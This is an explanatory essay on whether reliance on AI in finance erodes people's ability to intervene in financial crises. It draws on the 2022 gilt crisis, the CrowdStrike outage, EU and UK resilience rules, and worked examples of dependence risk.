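# Dependence on AI in the economy and the human ability to intervene in financial crises

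## What it takes for people to stop a financial crisis

A financial crisis is a period in which banks, funds or markets stop providing services that the economy cannot do without for long. These services, called core economic functions, include payments, lending, trading and liquidity management (keeping enough cash at hand to pay what falls due). An intervention is a deliberate act by a central bank, supervisor or firm to stop, slow or redirect a crisis. As firms hand more of these functions to artificial intelligence (AI), central bankers and economists have begun to ask whether people will still be able to intervene. The answer depends on what an intervention requires, which is easiest to see in a crisis that people stopped.

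### How trouble spreads

Firms fail all the time without causing a crisis. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads from one firm or market to the next until the financial system can no longer serve the economy.

A financial crisis can spread through bank runs. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but a bank lends most of that money out for years, so it cannot repay everyone at once, even if its loans are sound. Depositors who expect others to withdraw therefore have good reason to withdraw first, and if enough of them do, a bank that would otherwise have survived can fail. Customers with deposits above the insured limit have the most to lose. Wilkins (2024) observes that heavy reliance on uninsured deposits raises the potential for mass withdrawals, including when fast-rising interest rates expose risks that a bank has managed badly.

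Another mechanism is the fire sale. A fund that has borrowed to buy bonds must give its lenders more collateral when bond prices fall. If it has no cash, it sells bonds, which pushes the price down further and exposes other borrowers to the same demand. Each seller may be acting sensibly. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) describes the choice at the onset of a crisis as "run or stay". A firm that stays while the others run may go bankrupt, and a firm that runs when no crisis comes has sold needlessly. A firm therefore needs to guess what the majority will do and do it first. *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026) adds that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and survival on the remaining one.

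### The tools of intervention

The oldest remedy is emergency lending. The central bank lends cash to a bank against collateral, meaning assets the central bank may keep if the borrower defaults, so that the bank does not have to sell those assets in a hurry. A central bank can also buy the assets itself when other buyers have disappeared. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) explains why officials prefer to lend where they can. A loan ends on a known date, and the borrower keeps the asset and its risk. The public bears a loss only if the borrower defaults and the collateral falls short. If the central bank buys the asset, it bears the risk of a fall in price from the first day. But lending does little to help a firm that already owes too much.

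Deposit guarantees work mostly by preventing runs, since depositors who know they will be repaid have little reason to join one. If a bank fails anyway, the authorities can close it, sell it to a stronger bank, or turn some of its debts into shares so that it can keep operating. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Gilts are UK government bonds. A bond's yield is the return a buyer will earn at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

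Many UK pension schemes have promised to pay fixed benefits decades into the future. They hold long-dated gilts because their prices move roughly in step with the present value of those promises. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let a scheme do this partly with borrowed money, which leaves more of its own money for shares and other assets with higher returns. By 2022, LDI strategies covered over £1 trillion.

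The borrowing was the weak point, as an example based on a Bank of England illustration shows. Suppose a fund owns £100 of gilts, half bought with borrowed money, so its capital is £50. If gilt prices fall by 30%, the gilts are worth £70, the debt is still £50, and the capital is down to £20. The gilts were worth twice the fund's capital and are now worth three and a half times as much as it. To get back to twice without new money, the fund must sell £30 of gilts into a falling market. If it sold none, a further fall of about 29% would wipe out its remaining capital.

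Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the sequence of events in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

On Friday 23 September the government announced its "Growth Plan", a package of tax cuts and other measures. Long-term gilt yields rose by 30 basis points that day, and sterling fell by about 4% against the dollar. Bank staff, who regularly telephone market participants, heard the first concerns from LDI managers about what would happen if the moves persisted. The Bank's executives discussed the market reaction over the weekend. On Sunday evening, as Asian markets opened, they saw sterling falling again.

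On Monday the yield on 30-year gilts rose by about another 50 basis points. The calls grew worse into the evening. Taken at face value, they implied that at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts would have to be sold quickly, in a part of the market where average daily trading was about £12 billion.

Yields fell by 20 basis points early on Tuesday, and fund managers thought they might be able to sell in a more orderly way. That afternoon the executives briefed the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's committee for the stability of the whole financial system. By evening the 30-year yield was 67 basis points higher than it had been that morning. Several managers told the Bank that, at those prices, multiple funds were likely to owe more than they owned and would probably have to begin winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to these funds would then hold large quantities of gilts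 as collateral and would probably sell them.

Bank staff worked through the night on a response, in close contact with the Treasury. On Wednesday morning the Financial Policy Committee recommended action, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Late that morning the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, starting the same day. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day.

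*Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022) recounts the alternatives that Hauser and his colleagues at the Bank rejected before turning to purchases as a last resort. Central bank lending could not be the main answer because the funds had run out of assets to pledge for new loans and needed less debt anyway. Letting the funds miss payments for a while was infeasible, too small in effect or too harmful to innocent parties. New capital from the pension schemes would have solved the problem, and the schemes as a group could afford it. Higher yields had lowered the value of their assets, but had lowered the present value of their pension promises by more; on one index Hauser cites, the schemes' net assets nearly tripled between the end of 2021 and September 2022. But the procedures for moving the money dated from calmer times and took too long. Pooled funds, each with many small and medium-sized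 schemes as investors, were the slowest.

The Bank gave the funds 13 working days, until 14 October, to repair their positions. Alexander and colleagues report that staff set this deadline by asking how much the funds had to adjust and estimating how long that would take at full speed. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day but accepted only relatively distressed prices, to discourage anyone who did not need to sell. In the first six auctions it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion offered. Demand came late, and in the final week the Bank doubled the daily limit and added index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation and which LDI funds held in large amounts. It bought £19.3 billion in all and had sold all of it by 12 January 2023.

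Nobody can know how bad things would have become if the Bank had not stepped in that Wednesday. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts quickly rejected talk of a widespread collapse of pension funds, and that the Pensions Regulator thought most schemes had sensible arrangements for meeting collateral calls. These points do not fully answer the Bank's case, which was about the gilt market. A scheme could be solvent while its LDI fund was trying to sell bonds that nobody would buy, and some funds had already tried and failed to sell gilts.

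### Five conditions

The case has everything a successful intervention needs: time, information, skill, working tools, and a substitute for whatever it stops or replaces.

The Bank of England had little time, and the information it needed was hard to get. It did not regulate LDI funds, most of which were legally based outside the UK, and Cunliffe told MPs that it had never run stress tests on them. It did have prices, trading spreads and transaction records, but Hauser (2023) says in *Looking through a glass onion* that these measures "were not enough to trigger action", since a sharp rise in yields might simply reflect economic news. The Bank had to talk directly to the funds and other traders to learn how much forced selling was under way and how much more would follow if yields kept rising.

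Those conversations were useful because the Bank's staff knew what to ask and how much of the answer to believe. The same staff then had to decide which bonds to buy, at what price and for how long, knowing that too high a price would reward sellers who were not in difficulty. Part of this skill came from preparation. After the market turmoil of March 2020, central banks had set up a working group, co-led by Hauser, on how to deal with markets that stop functioning. It published its conclusions in May 2022, four months before the Bank needed them.

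The index-linked gilts best illustrate how a missing tool can delay an intervention. The Bank knew of difficulties in that market around 28 September, but it had never bought such bonds in its monetary policy operations and, as Cunliffe (2022) explained in a second letter to the committee, had no operational capacity to do so. Its staff had to build that capacity, and the purchases began on 11 October. The delay was tolerable on the first Wednesday because dealers could still buy index-linked gilts from the funds and sell conventional ones to the Bank. If the dealers had already been unable to take on more bonds, the Bank might have made a sound decision overnight and been unable to carry it out.

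Stopping a harmful process helps little if the economy needs it and nothing else can perform it. The need for a substitute is easy to overlook because one was available in 2022, when private buyers had withdrawn and the Bank took their place for 13 working days while the ordinary dealers kept handling the trades. Authorities who close a failing bank also need a substitute, since its customers must be able to make payments and withdraw money somewhere the next morning.

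### The arithmetic of time

The condition of time can be written as an inequality, with both sides counted from the start of the shock:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is irreversible

For the gilt crisis the figures are roughly these.

| Stage | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the Growth Plan on Friday 23 September to Monday evening, when the calls pointed to £50 billion of forced sales | about 3½ days |
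| Decide | From Monday evening to Wednesday morning, including the overnight design work | about 1½ days |
| Act | From the decision on Wednesday morning to the announcement late that morning | hours |
| Damage irreversible | From Friday to Wednesday 28 September, when the funds expected to begin winding up | about 5 days, plus the hours before mass selling took hold |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, because staff had heard the first worries on Friday and were still gathering information while they decided. On any reasonable division, the left side is about five days and the right side only slightly longer, so the Bank had a margin of hours. Two of those five days were a weekend, when the gilt market was closed. The pension schemes had the money but failed the same test because they took too long to act.

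The purchases changed the right side of the inequality by delaying irreversible damage by 13 working days. This was long enough for the slower remedy, new capital from the schemes, to arrive. The purchases did not repair any of the funds.

### Where AI comes in

In the gilt crisis, people noticed the problem, judged it and decided how to respond. AI can also play a part, and Danielsson distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, AI assists and a person makes every decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself, but a person supervises it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone taking part in its decisions while it runs.

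The second and third degrees have become practical with AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions, such as moving money or trading, with little step-by-step instruction. Breeden (2026), Cunliffe's successor as deputy governor, argues in *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Intervention therefore depends heavily on supervision, and a supervisor who is entitled to step in can do so only if the five conditions hold. An agent that moves deposits in seconds shortens the time until damage is irreversible. A bank whose staff no longer manage its liquidity themselves may lack the skill to take the work back, or a substitute for the AI. AI could also shorten the time needed to intervene, the other side of the inequality, by helping officials notice trouble sooner and compare responses faster.

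The central question is whether handing core economic functions to AI leaves people with enough time, information, skill, working tools and substitutes to stop a crisis.

As of early December 2026, no financial crisis has tested this directly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated 26 November, describes volatile markets and recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to control, but finds that the UK financial system has been resilient. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, as warning that agents may in future move deposits faster than banks can respond, while Crosman's *AI agent bank runs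 possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A response that took about five days, as the Bank of England's did in 2022, would come far too late in a crisis lasting even a few hours.

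## How losing the ability to intervene differs from operational and concentration risk

Losing the ability to intervene calls for different remedies from the technology risks that banks and regulators already manage, though it is easily confused with them. A bank can buy a second data centre and still employ nobody who could do the work that its computers do.

### Three familiar risks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. This includes legal risk but not strategic or reputational risk. Examples are a payment system crashing or a clerk sending money to the wrong account. An AI system's operational risk depends on how often it fails and how much those failures cost. Firms track outages, errors and losses,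 and reduce the risk with testing, backups and spare equipment.

Concentration risk is the risk that one failure will hit many firms because they rely on the same few suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 outage in cloud infrastructure (computing that firms rent over the internet) that affected numerous financial firms. Concentration can be hard to see because firms with different suppliers may all depend on one company further up the supply chain, as the Bank of England (2024) points out in a supervisory statement written with two other regulators. The statement also notes that concentration sometimes makes firms more resilient. The danger is greater when the service is hard to replace and the firms using it are important to the financial system.

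Common-model risk is the risk that firms using the same or similar AI models make the same mistake or act at the same time, even without an outage. In the Bank of England's example, firms that rely on one supplier's model buy or sell together. The model may also "drift", meaning it performs worse as conditions move away from the data it learned from, and every firm using it then suffers at once.

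Suppose ten lenders each use a model with a 5% chance of misjudging an unfamiliar shock. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more lenders misjudge it is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model, the chance that all ten misjudge it is 1 in 20. The average number of mistaken lenders is the same in both cases, half a lender per shock, but only the second case is likely to produce a crisis.

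Counting suppliers is a poor way to measure this risk, because two suppliers may train their models on the same historical data, and a single supplier may give each client a different model. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working on simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents would herd. The work could also explore whether changing the agents' objectives would reduce herding.

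### Whether people could take over

Even when the answers to the first three questions are reassuring, a fourth remains, which is whether people could take over if they had to. Dependence risk is the risk that people could not, because they lack the time, information, skill, tools or substitute they would need. A thought experiment shows how this risk differs from the others.

Suppose ten banks have each handed liquidity management to an AI system. The three familiar risks are all low, because every bank uses a different supplier, the suppliers share no data centres or software, the models learned from different data, and none of the systems has had an outage in ten years.

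Suppose one bank's system begins to misjudge how fast depositors are withdrawing money, and keeps lending out cash that the bank will need by the afternoon. The system is still running, so no outage alarm sounds. To correct the error, someone has to notice that the forecast is wrong, work out how much cash the bank needs, find which bonds it can still pledge, and call lenders who will deal at short notice. If the people who used to do this left years ago, the bank can't correct the system or manage without it.

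If the bank had already connected and tested one of the other nine systems, it could switch to that one, and this would lower the risk considerably. But a bank that starts from nothing is unlikely to connect a new system to its accounts and lenders in an afternoon. And if the two systems disagreed about how much cash the bank needed, someone would still have to judge which was right.

In the opposite case, all ten banks use one dominant supplier, whose service stops at nine in the morning. They all lose their systems at once, but each keeps a team that practises doing the work by hand. Suppose a bank normally makes 100,000 payments a day, and 1,000 of them cannot wait until tomorrow. A team of 25 people who each handle 40 payments can send those 1,000. The bank will lose money and anger many customers, but the economy will still get the payments it cannot do without. If 10,000 payments were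 urgent, the same team would complete only a tenth of them. A manual team therefore needs both practice and enough people for the urgent work.

The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU financial system as a whole, also list concentration and complete reliance on AI separately. The table sets out the four risks.

| Risk | Cause | Example | Measure | Usual remedy |
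|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | A process, person or system fails, or an outside event disrupts it | A payment system crashes after a faulty update | Frequency of outages and errors, size of losses, time to recover | Testing, backups, spare equipment |
| Concentration | Many firms rely on the same few suppliers | A cloud outage stops services at many banks | Each supplier's share of important services, and how hard it is to replace | Several suppliers, official oversight of the largest |
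| Common-model | Firms use the same or similar models | Lenders all misprice the same new kind of loan | How closely the models' decisions and errors match, above all under stress | Different models and data, joint stress tests |
| Dependence | People lack what they need to run or correct a function without the AI | A system misjudges a bank's cash needs and nobody on the staff can redo the calculation | Share of urgent work that people can complete in time without the AI | None is standard yet; candidates include practised teams and a working fallback |

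Most of the available statistics concern the first two rows. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems. That figure doesn't show whether firms could work without AI, because a firm could keep or lose a capable manual team whether it buys its AI or builds it in-house.

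### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update made Falcon look for 21 inputs when another part of the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have touched and crashed. Falcon ran deep inside Windows, so Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed the error, and the company had not tried the update on a small group of customers first.

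Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, fewer than 1% of the total. The affected machines included some at airlines, hospitals and banks. The London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements, although trading continued.

This was an operational failure because a defective file passed a defective check. It was also a concentration failure because otherwise unrelated firms had installed the same product. But people could repair it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed could not simply download the correction, so technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete one file. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. The work was slow, but ordinary IT staff could do it from written instructions. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were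 online again by 29 July.

The repair was possible because the crashed screens made the failure obvious, engineers understood the code well enough to find the fault quickly, and the machines worked again once the file was removed. Most importantly, Falcon protected the work of banks and airlines but did not do it for them, so a firm could run for a while without it, at some risk of attack.

Delta Air Lines came closer to a dependence failure. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Delta said its system for matching crews to flights was taking the longest to restore and needed the most manual support. Staff could restart computers but could not quickly work out by hand where thousands of pilots and cabin crew were and which flights they could legally work. But the system eventually caught up, and passengers could book with other airlines.

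For an example of a full dependence failure in finance, suppose the faulty software in this incident had been an AI system that decided which payments a bank should release. Its errors would look like ordinary decisions, so the bank would notice them late. Engineers could not fix it by deleting a faulty file, because the fault would lie in what the model had learned. The previous version would have the same fault, and nobody at the bank would have made these decisions by hand for years. Switching the system off would stop the errors but also the payments, so the bank would have to choose between a harmful service and no service, however many technicians it employed.

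### What the EU and UK rules require

The EU's main rules on technology failures in finance are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, DORA requires financial firms to be able to withstand, respond to and recover from disruptions involving information and communication technology.

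Under DORA, firms set their own recovery time targets according to how critical each function is, but recital 50 (Springlex online edition, 2022) states that they must also assess the effect on the market as a whole. Firms must test their continuity plans, and the systems behind critical or important functions, at least once a year.

Firms also need exit plans for outside services that support those functions. Article 28 (reproduced in Springlex, 2022) requires a firm to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to clients. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and identify "alternative solutions", which can mean another supplier or bringing the work back in-house.

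The UK regime puts duties directly on the suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) then jointly oversee those services. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

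Under the Bank of England's 2024 statement, a designated supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, including at least one limit on time. In setting this level, it should assume that disruption will happen rather than focus on how likely it is. At least once a year, it must test whether it could stay within that level in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the loss of key technology or a failure during a major update. Before changing a service, it should plan what to do if the change goes wrong, which may mean reversing it. CrowdStrike's update shows why that rule makes sense, but also its limits, since reversing the update did not restore the machines that had already crashed.

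Suppliers must also prepare for the end of a service, including its transfer to another company or back to the client. They must return the client's data and give reasonable support during the transition. But they do not have to hand over their intellectual property beyond what an orderly transition requires. A bank that had left its lending decisions to a supplier's model might therefore get its records back but not the method the model used to make those decisions.

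Both sets of rules depend on a substitute being available, which neither can guarantee. Lawmakers and regulators know that some services are hard to replace, and they treat this as a reason to watch a supplier more closely, but a firm still needs an alternative to switch to if it is to carry out an exit plan. The British regulators mention manual processing as a way to limit the spread of a disruption when automated systems fail, but this works only if a firm still has people who can do it. The supplier's scenario tests should sometimes cover the absence of its own key staff, but that doesn't test whether a bank's staff could take over from the supplier's AI. Neither regime specifically requires a firm to show that its people could run a critical function without AI, although a firm could include such an exercise in its existing tests.

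The UK has designated cloud suppliers as critical third parties, but no company whose main business is developing AI. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, effective 13 July 2026. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell AI, but the oversight covers only the specific services that regulators consider systemic. The first four companies have until July 2027 to carry out their first scenario tests. EU authorities had already designated 19 technology suppliers under DORA when the UK made its first designations, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech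 firms as critical to financial system*.

A remedy for concentration can move the problem elsewhere. The payment technology company Form3 runs its services on several cloud providers at once, which protects its clients if one provider fails. But Form3 has become so important to those clients that the Treasury now counts it as critical.

The Treasury may designate AI developers next. The Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee welcomed the July designations and, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), thinks specific AI firms may need designating as the use of AI grows. Breeden told the committee in April that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial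 stability. That test suits operational and concentration risk, but it would be harder to apply to a bank's own AI, or to a reliable service whose users had gradually forgotten how to work without it.

### Whether dependence is only severe operational risk

A risk manager might reply that none of this needs a new category. The Basel definition of operational risk covers inadequate people as well as failed systems, and a bank whose staff cannot run its payments has inadequate people for an emergency. Regulators already tell firms to expect disruption and prepare for it. On this view, dependence is operational risk with a very long recovery time, and a separate label would only add bureaucracy.

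As a matter of definition, this is largely right. The difficulty is in measurement, because the usual measures of operational risk can improve while dependence grows worse. The Basel formula for the capital that larger banks must hold against operational risk shows how. It starts with an amount based on the size of the bank's business, B, and multiplies it by a factor based on past losses:

factor = ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

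Here L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. If L equals B, the factor is 1. If the bank has had no losses, the factor falls to about 0.54, so the required capital falls by almost half. A bank that relied on AI for ten years without a loss would therefore get the lowest possible factor, even if it had dismissed everyone who could do the work. National supervisors may fix the factor at 1, as the EU and the UK have done. The requirement then depends neither on past losses nor on whether people could take over.

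This kind of problem can also begin without a failure inside a firm. In 2022, a missing capacity delayed the Bank of England's purchases of index-linked gilts, even though no system had broken down and the Bank had suffered no operational loss.

Average downtime can also understate the problem. Suppose a payment system run by people fails once a year and takes one day to restore, while its AI replacement fails once in ten years but takes ten days, because nobody can do the work in the meantime. Both are down for an average of one day a year, but the ten-day outage is much more dangerous to the economy, because firms that can get through a day without payments may run out of cash well before the tenth.

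A bank can reasonably leave dependence on AI to its operational-risk department if the department measures it directly. The department would have to run an exercise in which staff handle a realistic volume of urgent work without the AI, and time how long they take.

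## How far finance already depends on AI, and why dependence grows

Most financial firms now use AI, and very few let it act freely. Neither fact shows how well they would cope without it.

### What the surveys found

The newest detailed figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that replied, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the surveys differed in sample and scope. The 2026 survey closed on 31 July, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the answers are already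 four months old.

A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms, could act within fixed rules at 46%, and needed a person's approval only for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year.

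The most quoted global figure is that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, including those only experimenting with it. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *An eye on AI in financial services* that only about 21% of firms had moved beyond the pilot stage. It thinks these are mostly young technology companies whose products have rules and risk limits built in. A firm with one AI research assistant counts towards the 52% as much as a firm whose agents move money.

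Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images), according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In a speech reported in the article, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most uses involve limited autonomy, but that AI agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

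Officials have drawn similar conclusions. In April 2026 Breeden told the Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By November the Financial Policy Committee still saw only limited use of agents in important functions, but the Bank of England judged that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability, and that common technologies and providers were tying firms more closely together. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

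### What AI does in each function

Banks use AI to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report a strong increase in AI use at European banks between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring and fraud detection. A bank may use the score to decide on a small loan automatically, while a person normally decides on a large business loan. If the AI stopped working, the bank could ask loan officers to decide or return to an older scorecard, a simple formula that awards points for income, debts and payment history. Either would be slower or less accurate, but many borrowers can wait a few days.

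Fraud checks are probably where finance already depends most on AI. A bank must approve or block a card payment within a second or so, too quickly for a person to review it. Staff review only a small share of payments, usually those the system flags. Without AI, a bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking payments above a certain amount. Payments would continue, but the bank would have to accept more fraud or turn away more honest customers.

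Computers have executed much of the trading on large exchanges for years, mostly by following rules that people wrote. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that trading firms were using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms find it hard to predict what such systems will do and to set reliable limits on them in fast-changing markets. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions on its own. If these more autonomous systems disappeared, markets could still open, but research would be slower and surveillance weaker.

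There are few figures on AI use in liquidity management. AI can forecast the day's incoming and outgoing payments, and the treasurer, who manages the firm's cash, can then decide whether to borrow. An agent doing the whole job would have to initiate payments or trades. At most 9% of the UK firms expected to let agents do either, so few of them can have handed over the whole job. If AI became unavailable, treasurers who still knew how to work without it could go back to spreadsheets and telephone calls.

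Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had so far used AI agents mainly for recommendations, and that people still executed the transactions. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step. The systems that move money between banks must produce predictable and legally certain results, whereas an AI model's output is probabilistic. The Bank of England's July report cites the International Monetary Fund on this tension. Payment systems could therefore keep running without AI, though with cruder fraud checks.

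Supervisors use AI too. The Bank of England uses it to help forecast economic growth and distress at banks, and is exploring language models that extract data for its supervisors. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank has 2,000 agents for its 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. The number of agents is a poor measure of dependence, since an agent may only summarise documents. Officials can still read a bank's accounts themselves and phone market participants, as they did in 2022.

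### Use and dependence

A survey that asks whether banks use AI in lending doesn't show whether they depend on it. A bank that uses AI to double-check its loan officers would truthfully answer yes, as would a bank that has replaced all its loan officers with AI, but only the second depends on it.

To tell them apart, regulators would need to know how many cases each function handles a day, how many of those cannot wait, and how many the AI decides without human review. They would also need the number of employees who have done the work by hand in the past year and the number of cases each can handle in a day. For older systems kept as a fallback, they would need to know when the firm last ran them at full volume and how long it would take to switch them on.

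A firm that neither understands nor monitors an AI system will struggle to correct it, though it might still be able to do without it. Surveys suggest that many UK firms may be in this position. The Chinese article reports that only 24% of firms in the 2026 UK survey said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and that 81% relied mainly on assurances from suppliers. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in 2024, nearly half of the AI users among 118 firms only partly understood the AI they used. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms in the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

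The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how important AI tools are to UK firms in general. That is closer to dependence, although a firm can consider a tool important and still have a good fallback. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026) is an ECB study of AI adoption. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it draws on surveys with definitions and questions too different to compare directly, and it calls for better data on AI use. It also finds that firms can share risks through the same technology even when they use it for different tasks, so counting firms by task would miss part of the problem.

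### How use becomes dependence

A bank can come to depend on AI without deciding to. It usually first adopts AI to cut costs, and keeps its staff and old system as a precaution. If the AI works well, the bank can offer cheaper loans and faster answers, and its rivals must follow or lose customers. Governments sometimes add to the pressure. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) calls scaling AI "a strategic imperative" for growth and competitiveness.

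After a bank has used AI for a few years without trouble, keeping a backup looks like waste. The bank stops replacing loan officers who leave, and it shuts down the old system to save maintenance costs. The remaining officers get less practice, so their skills may fade too.

Employment figures so far show little sign of this step. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But the survey covered firms in general, not just those in finance, and total employment can hide a loss of staff who could take over from the AI in an emergency. For example, a bank that moves 90 loan officers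 into sales still employs as many people as before.

The volume of work also grows, because a bank that can make a lending decision for pennies can profitably offer loans too small to justify an hour of a loan officer's time. Customers adjust too. A shop that can borrow within a minute may keep less cash in reserve, and a delay would then hurt it more. Similar changes could spread through the whole economy.

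By this stage the bank can't easily go back to working without AI. It would have to hire and train more people than it ever employed, while charging prices it can sustain only with AI.

### A week without AI

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 applications a day for short-term business loans, which firms often need to pay wages or suppliers. Its 100 loan officers each decide 20 applications a day, just enough to keep up. The bank then adopts an AI system that decides 96% of applications and refers the rest to people. Over several years, faster and cheaper loans raise applications to 5,000 a day. The AI refers 200 of these, so the bank keeps ten loan officers.

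One Monday the AI stops working, and it stays down for five working days. The backlog at the end of the week is

backlog = days × (applications a day − staff × applications each can decide in a day)

The table compares the bank's position with what would have happened if only the staff or only the volume had changed.

| Situation | Applications a day | Loan officers | Decided in five days | Backlog |
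|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fewer staff, same volume | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Same staff, higher volume | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Fewer staff, higher volume | 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 24,000 |

In this example, the growth in volume adds more to the backlog than the job cuts do. A bank that had cut no jobs would still be 15,000 applications behind.

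Ten loan officers would need 120 working days to clear a backlog of 24,000 applications by hand, even if no new ones came in. Once the AI is working again, it can decide most of them quickly. But if it refers the usual 4% to the loan officers, they will have 960 more difficult cases when they are already fully occupied with the 200 that arrive each day. They could catch up only by working overtime or getting help.

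As with payments, the bank could reduce the harm by handling urgent cases first, since its ten loan officers can decide 200 cases a day. A working old scorecard would help even more.

### Why sensible choices can add up to a bad result

The bank would need 250 loan officers to decide all 5,000 applications by hand, 240 more than it has. At £60,000 each, the extra staff would cost £14.4 million a year, or about £11.50 per application. Suppose a week-long failure happens once in 20 years and costs the bank £40 million in lost business, an average of £2 million a year. Spending £14.4 million a year to avoid an average loss of £2 million makes no commercial sense, and a rival that didn't hire the extra staff could charge less.

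The bank's customers may not suffer much either, if it is the only one to fail. With ten banks of equal size, the other nine would each receive about 11% more applications, which their AI systems could probably handle. Each bank therefore relies on the others as its fallback.

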